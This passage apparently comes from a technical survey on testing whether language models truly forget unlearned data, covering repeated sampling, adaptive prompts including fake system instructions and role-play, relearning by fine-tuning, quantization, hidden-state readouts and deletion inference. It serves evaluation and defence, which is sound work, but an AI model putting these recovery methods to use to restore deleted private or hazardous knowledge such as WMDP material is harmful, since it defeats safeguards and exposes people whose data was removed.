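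Leakage also depends on *top-p*, a setting that restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. The TOFU figures above are for unrestricted sampling. With top-p at 0.2, leakage hardly grew with k. A company that runs the model on its own servers could therefore prevent much of this leakage by lowering top-p, without removing the fact from the weights.

### What a retrained model gives away

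Reisizadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data that left out the 20 authors. It produced 62% of the "deleted" facts within 128 answers, although it had never been trained on them.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Excess recovery at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 |
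| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

The retrained model's successes must be guesses. An author's gender has few plausible values, a name can suggest a birthplace, and some questions contain part of the answer. 128 attempts will often include a correct answer even when each guess is unlikely to be right.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. The last column supports this for GradDiff, which works much like NegGrad+, and for NPO, since both leak clearly more than retraining. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retaining differently, leaks 55% of the facts within 128 answers, but retraining leaks more, so these scores give no evidence that BLUR-NPO retained any of the facts it was meant to forget.

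The budget can also change the ranking. LoUK, another fine-tuning method, leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on the first answer but more over 128 answers. Its leakage is far below the retrained model's at k = 1 but within 0.02 of it at k = 128, so agreement at one budget doesn't show that a method reproduces retraining.

RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. After each round of unlearning, it samples answers from the current model, adds the ones that still reveal a fact to the forget set, and trains against them. For someone who wants to keep a fact from customers, 0.041 is an excellent result, and the model's answers about the retained authors didn't get worse. But it is still far from the result of retraining. A tester who knows the answers could pick one of the 400 questions at random, draw 128 replies, and call the model "unlearned" if none was right. This would happen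 for 96% of the questions with the RULE model and 38% with the retrained one, an advantage of 0.58. An attacker could use the gap too, because if a question has only two or three plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, that one is probably the deleted answer.

RULE did much worse on MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles. Its leakage there rose from 0.15 with one answer to 0.68 with 128, while NPO's rose from 0.23 to 0.94.

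*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later TOFU experiment in which leak@64 was 84.3% for the original model and rose to 96.7% after RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text in a random direction. RMU can't have taught the model more about the authors, but it may have made the answers more varied, so that 64 of them covered more of the possible guesses. NPO scored 75.9% in this experiment and 69.2% at the same k in the earlier one, so such figures are best compared only within one study.

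When no retrained model exists, a tester can use another baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with 5,000 similar passages written after training. Given the preceding text, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones. Predictability alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are much better evidence of memorisation.

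Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested facts much closer to Adler's number. He took 500 training documents that contained a real email address or telephone number, gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, and drew 32 continuations for each. As a control, he repeated the query with text from an unrelated document, because a model may produce a very common address in any context. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model reproduced the exact address or number only when given the correct preceding text. This control is weaker than a retrained model. If the preceding text names a person and an employer, a model could guess the address from the usual pattern, and the control wouldn't detect that. Nobody had tried to delete anything from this model, so the result shows how often a deletion method would face facts that can be extracted this way, but doesn't measure how well any method removes them.

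### Computing leakage without sampling

Drawing thousands of answers is a slow way to estimate a probability that the model computes anyway. For a given prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of getting exactly this answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = Pr(y₁ | x) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Pr(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A tester who knows the answer can feed it to the model and read off all these factors in a single pass. The chance of recovery in k samples is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. The tester must use the same sampling settings as the attacker, because restricting sampling to, say, the 40 most probable tokens gives all other tokens zero probability.

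The saving is largest for rare answers. If p is 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 samples just to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer once. A reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

An auditor who knows Adler's code can compute its probability in one pass. An attacker who doesn't know the code but can see token probabilities can compute the probability of each of the 10,000 codes. If each digit is one token, this takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 sets of next-digit probabilities. The attacker can also exploit a deletion that went too far. If gradient ascent has made 2893 the least probable code, no realistic number of samples will produce it, but the attacker can find it at the bottom of the ranking.

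The method gets harder when many different texts would count as the answer. A passage of 50 tokens has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, too many to add up their probabilities. Cooper and colleagues use a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that differ from the target by at most five edits. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all such texts, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 14%, while the lower bound for all close variants was 72%. In a sample of Wikipedia passages from a model's training data, the share with a probability of at least 0.001 was 1.4% when only exact matches counted and 2.6% when close variants also counted.

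These experiments used ordinary trained models, but the same arithmetic applies after unlearning. Close variants matter for a copyrighted passage but not for a code, where a near match such as 2894 is wrong. Questions like TOFU's have too many correct wordings to list, so sampling answers and scoring their meaning is still the practical choice.

### Prompts that adapt to the model

A fixed question may fail to recover a deleted fact because the model has learned to avoid that question, so attackers can vary the wording. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simple changes, such as translating the question or adding a few worked examples, could raise accuracy on deleted topics by up to 1,750%. The largest increase was on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where translation into Farsi raised accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected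 from guessing among four options.

The accuracy was below chance because the unlearned model usually didn't answer, which counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 51% of the time before translation and 47% after, about the same as the original model's 47%. Its accuracy implies that it answered roughly 2% of the questions before translation and 38% in Farsi. The model already had the knowledge, and translation made it use that knowledge. RMU models, by contrast, were right on only 27% to 42% of the questions they answered, so a large part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

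Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (August 2026) tested adaptive prompting in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They applied four unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion weights and used 40 TOFU questions about two deleted authors. The attacker could only send prompts and read replies. A second language model wrote eight types of prompt for each question, including role-play, false claims of authority and multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the reference answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

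| Model | All eight types | Multiple choice | Nearly plain question | Fake system instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 72.8% | 47.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 75.3% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 84.3% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The original model's average was 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had little effect. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The differences among these three methods are too small to rank them, since 2.5 percentage points is 8 of 320 replies and all the questions concern the same two authors.

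Gupta and colleagues contrast these success rates with a standard benchmark score, on which NPO, SimNPO and AltPO looked very similar to a model retrained without data about the authors. They conclude that the standard score gives false security. But they report no success rate for the retrained model under the same attack. If the three unlearned models really resemble it, the retrained model might also reach a high rate by guessing. Their main example is a prompt that made the SimNPO model output that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which one could guess from the name. The nearly plain questions also worked about as well as most of the disguised ones, so the result may depend less on the adaptive prompts than on the questions and the scoring.

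Other replies are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as the prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won, and the NPO model repeated word for word a long sentence about another author's parents. Some of the deleted information clearly survived, but the study can't show how much.

### Errors by the judge

In Gupta and colleagues' study, one researcher checked ten replies by hand, without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the judge's three errors were false alarms. In one of these, the reference answer gave the parents' occupations as florist and game developer, but the model replied architect and journalist, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. In the third error, the model revealed the fact in full, but the score of 0.190 fell just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that errors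 occur in both directions.

Gupta and colleagues also support the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (0.92) with the word overlap between reply and reference. On TOFU this is doubtful evidence for the judge, because a wrong answer can still have high word overlap. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues' 2025 study, a model says that an author writes fantasy, while the correct answer is historical fiction. The rest of the sentence matches, so the word overlap is 0.8 out of 1. A judge whose scores follow word overlap closely may be rewarding the form of the answer, as with the architect and the journalist.

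Word overlap can also miss leaks. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without adaptive prompts, only 3% of the replies passed a word-overlap threshold, and none did in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. A correct reply in another script shares almost no words with an English reference, so the scoring may explain these zeros. Multiple-choice tests can miss leaks too. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model picked the wrong option, but its written explanation contained part of the right one.

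### Knowing which candidate is right

The judge uses the reference answer, which an attacker doesn't have. To an attacker, "architect and journalist" looks as credible as "florist and game developer". AttackSuccess@B and leak@k therefore apply to an attacker who can check every candidate, or to a data owner who already knows the answer.

In the GPT-J experiment, the best attack put the answer among 20 candidates for 38% of the facts. Picking one of the 20 at random would give the right answer for about 2% of the facts. The best single guess was right for 18%, so the order of the candidates was informative, but an attacker who could check all 20 would recover 38%.

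Suppose the unlearned model gives Adler's number, 2893, in 1% of its answers. An attacker who collects 128 answers has a 72% chance of seeing it at least once. If the bank locks the account after three wrong codes, an attacker who tries the first three answers succeeds only 3% of the time.

More samples can solve this problem if the wrong answers are spread out. In 1,000 answers, 2893 would appear about ten times. If the model's other answers were random codes, each wrong code would appear 0.1 times on average, and probably none more than three times. The attacker could then identify the right code by its frequency, without checking any. This fails if the model often gives one particular wrong answer, for instance because the unlearning method trained it to give that substitute. The substitute is then the most frequent code, and 2893 is one of the rarer ones.

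### When no query succeeds

Recovering an unguessable fact through queries proves that the fact survived unlearning only when the prompt didn't supply it. A failed attack proves little, because a model can store a text and still give it a probability too low for the text to appear in any feasible number of samples. For example, Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's predictions for *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those for a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the later book could be through predictability alone, but only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 queries. Some of their thresholds were as low as 10⁻²¹. At that probability, an attacker sending a thousand queries per second would need several times the age of the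 universe to recover a passage.

Token probabilities can reveal some of what sampling misses, but they still describe only the model's output. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's internal vectors can encode a fact even when its output contains no information about it. The last layer turns an internal vector R into a score for each token, WR + b, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores. If moving R in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Information stored along that direction has no effect on the next token, so no prompt can bring it out at that step, but someone who can read R may still recover it.

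## Recovery experiments with access to the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can change them and can read internal vectors that queries don't reveal. Anyone can do this with an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. A fine-tuning service gives customers some of this ability by fine-tuning the model on training examples they submit and letting them query the result.

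If no query makes the model output Adler's number, fine-tuning can help show whether the number is gone from the weights or only suppressed. Fine-tuning can undo a learned tendency not to answer, but it can't restore a deleted number if the fine-tuning examples neither contain it nor make it easier to guess.

### Fine-tuning on some deleted facts to recover others

Complete removal, as Deeb and Roger define it, leaves zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. Nobody can compute that quantity directly for billions of weights, so they estimate it with an attack:

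1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into five groups of 157. The attacker gets four groups, which form the set T. The fifth group is V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.
5. Do the same with the original model.

The result is the *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T)

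The original model goes through the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format can raise accuracy too.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three sets of facts from pretraining, its main training phase. One set contained the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The third came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous knowledge. Many WMDP questions overlap, so Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785.

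They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They applied each method to ordinary sentences stating the facts but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. They also limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. The limit on unlearning strength doesn't explain these high rates, because the attack still recovered much of what the model had known about the years of events even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

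The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model answers 80% of the questions correctly. With four options, random guessing would get 25% right, a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both accuracies to correct for guessing lowers that rate to 83%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Fine-tuning on T might recover facts only when unlearning has taught the model a general habit, such as refusing to give any year. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model in which individual facts were suppressed. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy fell to 35% on the deleted birthdays and to 82% on the others.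 Fine-tuning on some of the deleted birthdays raised accuracy on the other deleted ones to 83%.

The attack also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning, after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths. Deeb and Roger expect the attack to fail if an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the model. It also can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because a skill doesn't divide into independent facts.

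### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The attacker may not need any deleted facts of the same kind. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied *benign relearning*, in which the fine-tuning text doesn't contain the answers the attacker wants. They had a small model unlearn 200 TOFU questions and answers about ten invented authors, and chose one book by each author as the target. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the same authors that never mentioned the target books. Afterwards the model again named *Le Petit Sultan*, an invented title that would be very hard to guess.

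In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on Harry Potter excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger" again produced the name Hermione Granger. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on a related topic loses most of its advantage in recovering unlearned material when every set of texts is used for the same number of training steps. BLUR, a benchmark unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method, had seemed to show that more closely related texts recover more. But its sets differed in size, and each model went through its set once, so a larger set meant more training steps. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum"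 filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then tested whether sentence structure matters more than topic. The targets were the full names of invented TOFU authors. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the target questions. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

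similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The average similarity to the target questions and answers was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same wording. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the set about the same authors recovered no names, however long it continued, even though that set contained the target names, for example in a sentence about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Fine-tuning on the set with the same wording recovered names within a few steps.

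An attacker who wants Adler's code may therefore gain more from fine-tuning on other customers' codes in similar sentences than from fine-tuning on facts about Adler. One likely reason is that unlearning lowers the probability of a whole pattern of answer, and training on that pattern raises it again. Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on similarly worded text pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the targets. They propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This made benign relearning much less effective, though the method may only suppress more patterns without removing the facts.

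In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observed the same process in networks small enough to read weight by weight. These two-layer networks learned to recognise combinations of inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers erased one combination and then fine-tuned the network only on others. On average, between 91% and 100% of the movement in the relevant weights lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. For a combination of four inputs, a move in a random direction would average about 42% along that line, so random drift can't explain the recovery, at least in these small networks.

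### Relearning time

An older test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the deleted data itself and counts the steps until its accuracy returns. Fast relearning suggests that the facts were still in the weights only if a model retrained without them would learn them much more slowly. If the unlearned model gives Adler's code after 20 steps, that is evidence the code remained if the retrained model needs 500 steps, but only weak evidence if it needs 25. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. The retrained model is the natural baseline, but it rarely exists for pretrained knowledge. A method can also improve its score by making all fine-tuning slower.

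Kodama and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other methods on small networks, and their results show how much the baseline matters. A *task vector* is the change in the weights when a model trains further on a concept, and subtracting it should erase the concept. *Distillation* trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data that lacks the concept. The table gives the median number of epochs (passes through the data) before the network again recognised 80% of the examples of the erased combination.

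| Erasure method | Fine-tuning on the erased combination | Fine-tuning only on other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | never within 60 epochs |

The distilled network can stand in for a retrained model because its weights for the erased combination did not resemble the original ones. It still learned the combination in only 17 epochs, so relearning it in seven epochs after gradient ascent does not prove that the knowledge had survived. Fine-tuning on other combinations was a much clearer test, since it never restored the combination in the distilled network.

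For pretrained knowledge, a developer can create a similar baseline by removing the relevant texts before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents such filtering as a way to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. An attacker has to teach a well-filtered model the missing knowledge from scratch, so a fair test of the filter needs far more training than the few hundred steps that are often enough to reverse unlearning.

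### What a fixed budget can show

Many studies fix the amount of fine-tuning in advance and report how much knowledge returns. That amount and the data given to the attacker vary widely between studies. For example, Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) and McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, 2026) used different data and numbers of steps to attack models that had unlearned WMDP material.

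| Study | Fine-tuning data | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Documents from the forget set | 50 documents, 5 epochs, at most 500 steps | Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points after RMU |
| McKinney and colleagues | Wikipedia, harmless biology papers or forget-set documents | 200 steps of 8 texts | Nearly all the suppressed biology knowledge returned |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | A small part of the forget set | 75 steps | Word-for-word recall of news articles after NPO rose from 0.3 to 41.5 |
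| Deeb and Roger | 628 other deleted facts | Up to 6 epochs at each of six learning rates | Recovery rate of at least 88% |

Training in Ataee and Triantafillou's study probably never reached the 500-step limit. If each document counts as one example, five passes through 50 documents, at four documents per step, take only about 63 steps. Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately kept the budget small to measure how easily the knowledge returns, not how much computing an attacker can use. They acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they use their results only to compare methods.

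The raw gains can mislead even as comparisons. Three of the methods gained at most 0.6 percentage points from the attack because they had barely changed the model. Gradient ascent and two other methods gained at most 1.2 points because they had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer ordinary questions either. Both groups could look robust in a table that listed only the gains.

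For RMU, the 27-point gain nearly matched the accuracy lost in unlearning. The study's other figures imply that the original model was right about 56% of the time, and RMU reduced that accuracy by 48% in relative terms, a loss of about 27 points.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also change the conclusion. McKinney and colleagues compared RMU, ELM, and their own method, K-FADE, which uses the curvature of the loss to change the model's other behaviour as little as possible. All three had reduced accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 64% to about 30%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles completely undid RMU and ELM. K-FADE held up best against the Wikipedia articles but not against papers on related, harmless biology, so a test that used only Wikipedia would have made it look much more robust than it was.

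Longer fine-tuning doesn't always make an attack stronger. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, success fell when fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps. Yoon and colleagues also saw recovery rise and fall during training, so a study that records only the final score can miss the peak.

A high score after fine-tuning may also reflect new learning. In the experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the original model scored 56.3 for word-for-word recall of news articles. Unlearning with SimNPO lowered the score to 13.9, and 75 steps of fine-tuning on data from the forget set raised it to 78.9. Recovery alone probably would not raise the score so far above the original, and the model could have learned more of the articles from the attacker's data.

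The same study presents PARS, which trains the model to make deleted facts hard to read from its internal vectors. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that PARS reduces word-for-word recall after the attack by 61% compared with SAM, a version of NPO built to resist relearning, but the scores in their results are 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a reduction of 35%.

A fine-tuning service can defend itself in a way that the publisher of an open-weight model can't. The provider still controls the weights and can apply the unlearning update again after each customer's fine-tuning:

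new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

McKinney and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions again, even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and that it worked best with K-FADE's update. The service can thus keep the knowledge from its customers without removing it from the model. Recovery success for the same model therefore also depends on whether the attacker or the provider can change the weights last.

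### Lower numerical precision

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether the attack taught the model something. Rounding the weights, or *quantization*, avoids this problem because it adds no outside information. If an unguessable fact reappears after rounding, the unlearned weights must have contained it. Companies often quantize models to reduce memory use. The 2025 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that quantization can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge, according to Ataee and Triantafillou.

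Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase small changes. With four bits per weight, only 16 values are available. Suppose they are 0.1 apart and include 0.35 and 0.45. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.432 to 0.428, both round to 0.45, and the change disappears. If it lowers a weight from 0.402 to 0.398, the weight crosses the midpoint and its rounded value drops from 0.45 to 0.35, a change 25 times as large as the original. If weights are spread evenly between the available values, rounding erases a change of 0.004 in about 96% of them and magnifies it in the other 4%. How much knowledge returns depends on the effect of those few large changes, so a tester has to measure it.

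This kind of recovery can happen without an attacker. A company might test the unlearned model at full precision, then round its weights to save money and bring Adler's number back by accident. The test should therefore use the same precision as the model that customers will query. Some methods keep the unlearning update in separate, added weights, so rounding the main weights would leave it intact. But anyone who downloads such a model can leave out the added weights.

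### Reading the hidden states

An attacker can also read the vectors that pass between the layers, known as *hidden states*, without changing the weights. The attack on GPT-J described earlier used the model's own output matrix to read them. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead train a new output matrix, or *readout*, for each layer. They train each readout on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, then use it to generate answers to the other 20%.

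One deleted fact was that Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM gave the year as 2004, 2000 and 2001 respectively, but readouts from a layer near the end of each model gave 2005. A single year is fairly easy to guess, but the averages show the same pattern. On the news articles, several methods left almost no word-for-word leakage in the models' outputs, while readouts from several layers still recovered significant amounts of text.

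How much can be recovered also depends on the form of the readout. RMU looked strong in an earlier test because a simple classifier attached to the unlearned model's hidden states could not choose the right option in multiple-choice questions. Readouts that could write free text recovered much more. A multiple-choice test can fail if unlearning scrambles the ranking of a few options, even when most of the information remains.

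But the readout also learns from the deleted answers used to train it. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split can put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. A readout could then predict some test answers from what it learned about the author in training. Training the same readout on a retrained model's hidden states would show how much of the score comes from such predictions. Reisizadeh and colleagues mainly compare the readouts with the unlearned models' own outputs, which shows that the readouts score higher but not how much of the difference is excess recovery.

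Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to detect surviving knowledge by comparing hidden states, without training a readout or running an attack. They take a question about a subject such as Harry Potter and write a second version without the identifying names. They run both versions through the model and subtract one hidden state from the other. The differences for many such questions should point in similar directions if the model retains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

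In ten language models, the differences scattered less for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered. Knowledge may not be the only reason, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. The TOFU differences might therefore scatter more even in a model that knew every author.

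Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and compared the scatter with the success of several attacks. When there was more scatter, examples in the prompt tended to recover less, with a rank correlation of −0.51 for their best measure. Different measures of the hidden states correlated with the success of other attacks, positively for some attacks and negatively for others. The method takes little compute and can flag suspicious cases, but it can't replace the attacks.

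### Whether one attack predicts another

No evaluator can try every attack, so it would help if resistance to fine-tuning predicted resistance to other attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues' results allow a small check because they tested both fine-tuning and an automated search for prompts that bring out the deleted answers. On TOFU, the five unlearning methods ranked in the same order of resistance under both attacks, except that PARS and NPO tied under fine-tuning. On the news questions, PARS was the most resistant of six methods and GradDiff the least under both attacks, but the order of the other four differed. For example, SAM was second best against the prompt search but tied with NPO after fine-tuning.

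This is weak evidence because it covers so few methods. It suggests that fine-tuning can identify very fragile methods, but that small differences in fine-tuning scores are poor predictors of how well a model will resist other attacks.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Tests on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, such as those in TOFU, are convenient, but their results may not apply to facts a model learned in pretraining.

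Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for invented people, then tested whether their attack could recover them after unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, compared with at least 88% for those two methods on pretrained facts. A rate of 35% is close to what guessing would give. If the original model was about 98% accurate, as in their experiment with hidden birthdays, that rate means an accuracy of 34%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31% after the same attack.

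They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result was sensitive to a small data error. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that version the attack recovered the deleted information. Once they removed the duplicates, the attack no longer recovered information deleted by GradDiff or by training on wrong answers.

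*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on real and invented people and landmarks, using two models that handle images and text. The models learned the invented examples through fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the invented examples collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others ruined the model. These experiments measure how fast answers disappear, not whether an attacker can recover them, but they agree with Deeb and Roger's finding that fine-tuned facts make unlearning look easier than it is for pretrained ones.

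Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Fine-tuned knowledge always has a perfect solution, which is to go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. This loses nothing that the earlier model knew. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier model to return to. Suppose the score on the target knowledge has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit of distance can lower it by at most K. The weights then have to move at least γ/K. If moving them a distance d costs at least μd²/2 − ε₀d on other knowledge, the total cost is at least

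μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here μ describes how sharply other knowledge degrades as the weights change, and ε₀ how much it could initially improve. The bound on this harm is positive when ε₀ is small enough, and for small ε₀, doubling the amount forgotten makes the bound about four times as large. But the proof assumes that every change to the weights harms other knowledge in this way, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption and don't present the bound as a universal guarantee.

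Whether a good result on invented facts should reassure Adler therefore depends on when the model learned the code. If a bank fine-tuned a finished model on its customers' emails, experiments with fine-tuned facts are close to Adler's situation, and the bank could remove the code completely by going back to the model from before the fine-tuning. If the email was in the pretraining data, the recovery rates of 88% and above are more relevant.

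## Adversaries who hold the model from before and after deletion

Suppose 100 people each report a number to a company, which publishes the average, 50. Adler, one of the 100, asks for deletion, and the company publishes a new average of 49.8 for the other 99. Anyone who kept the old figure can work out that the first total was 100 × 50 = 5,000 and the second was 99 × 49.8 = 4,930.2. The difference, 69.8, is Adler's number. The deletion was exact, because the new average is what the company would have published if Adler had never taken part.

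*Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example with sums to explain how perfect deletion can harm the person who asked for it. If people's numbers are independent, the new average alone contains no information about Adler's. But it reveals the total for everyone else, which the attacker can subtract from the old total to get Adler's number.

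A test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one can't detect this leak, because retraining itself causes it. The test has to measure what the two models reveal together. Its reference is a pair of models that were both trained without the record, which in the example would be two averages of 49.8. The tester should also run an attack on the original model alone, because the original may already give the fact away:

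leak added by the deletion = success with both models − success with the original alone

### Inferring which record was deleted

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested membership inference with both models. They trained classifiers, removed one record and retrained from scratch. The attacker could only query the original and retrained models and see the probability each assigned to every class. A second classifier, trained on the attacker's own shadow models, used both sets of probabilities to decide whether the record had been deleted or had never been in the data. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

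| Model and data | Ordinary test on the original model | Test with both models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, Adult income data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 images | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 images | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The largest increases were for simple models that had hardly memorised anything. Such a model gives much the same answers for training records as for unseen ones, so a test that uses only one model fails. But removing a record still shifts the model's answer for that record more than its answers for others. The attack barely worked on the digit classifier, so holding both models doesn't always help.

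Gao and colleagues define this kind of attack as a game called *deletion inference*. The adversary receives two records from the training data and queries the original model. A challenger then deletes one of the two records at random and retrains the model. The adversary queries the new model and says which record was deleted. Random guessing succeeds half the time. The adversary knows that a deletion took place, so the game measures only whether they can identify the deleted record.

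Their attack picks the record whose loss rose more. This works for a model that minimises its average training loss because, once the model no longer has to fit the deleted record, its average loss on the remaining records cannot rise and its loss on the deleted record cannot fall. The attack was right 99.8% of the time for linear regression on two small datasets, and between 69% and 88% of the time for logistic regression on four others. For a 19-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, it was right 96% to 98% of the time after 100 images were deleted together. Attacks built from an ordinary membership test reached at most about 90%.

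### Reconstructing a record from simple models

Gao and colleagues define *deletion reconstruction* as an attack in which the adversary receives no records and has to produce the deleted one by querying the two models, whereas in deletion inference the adversary already has the record. The attack succeeds if its guess lies within a distance r of the true record. Like any recovery attack, reconstruction can also be used for inference, here by comparing the guess with the two candidate records. If reconstruction succeeds with probability ρ, and two random records are within 2r of each other with probability at most δ, then deletion inference succeeds with probability at least ρ − δ.

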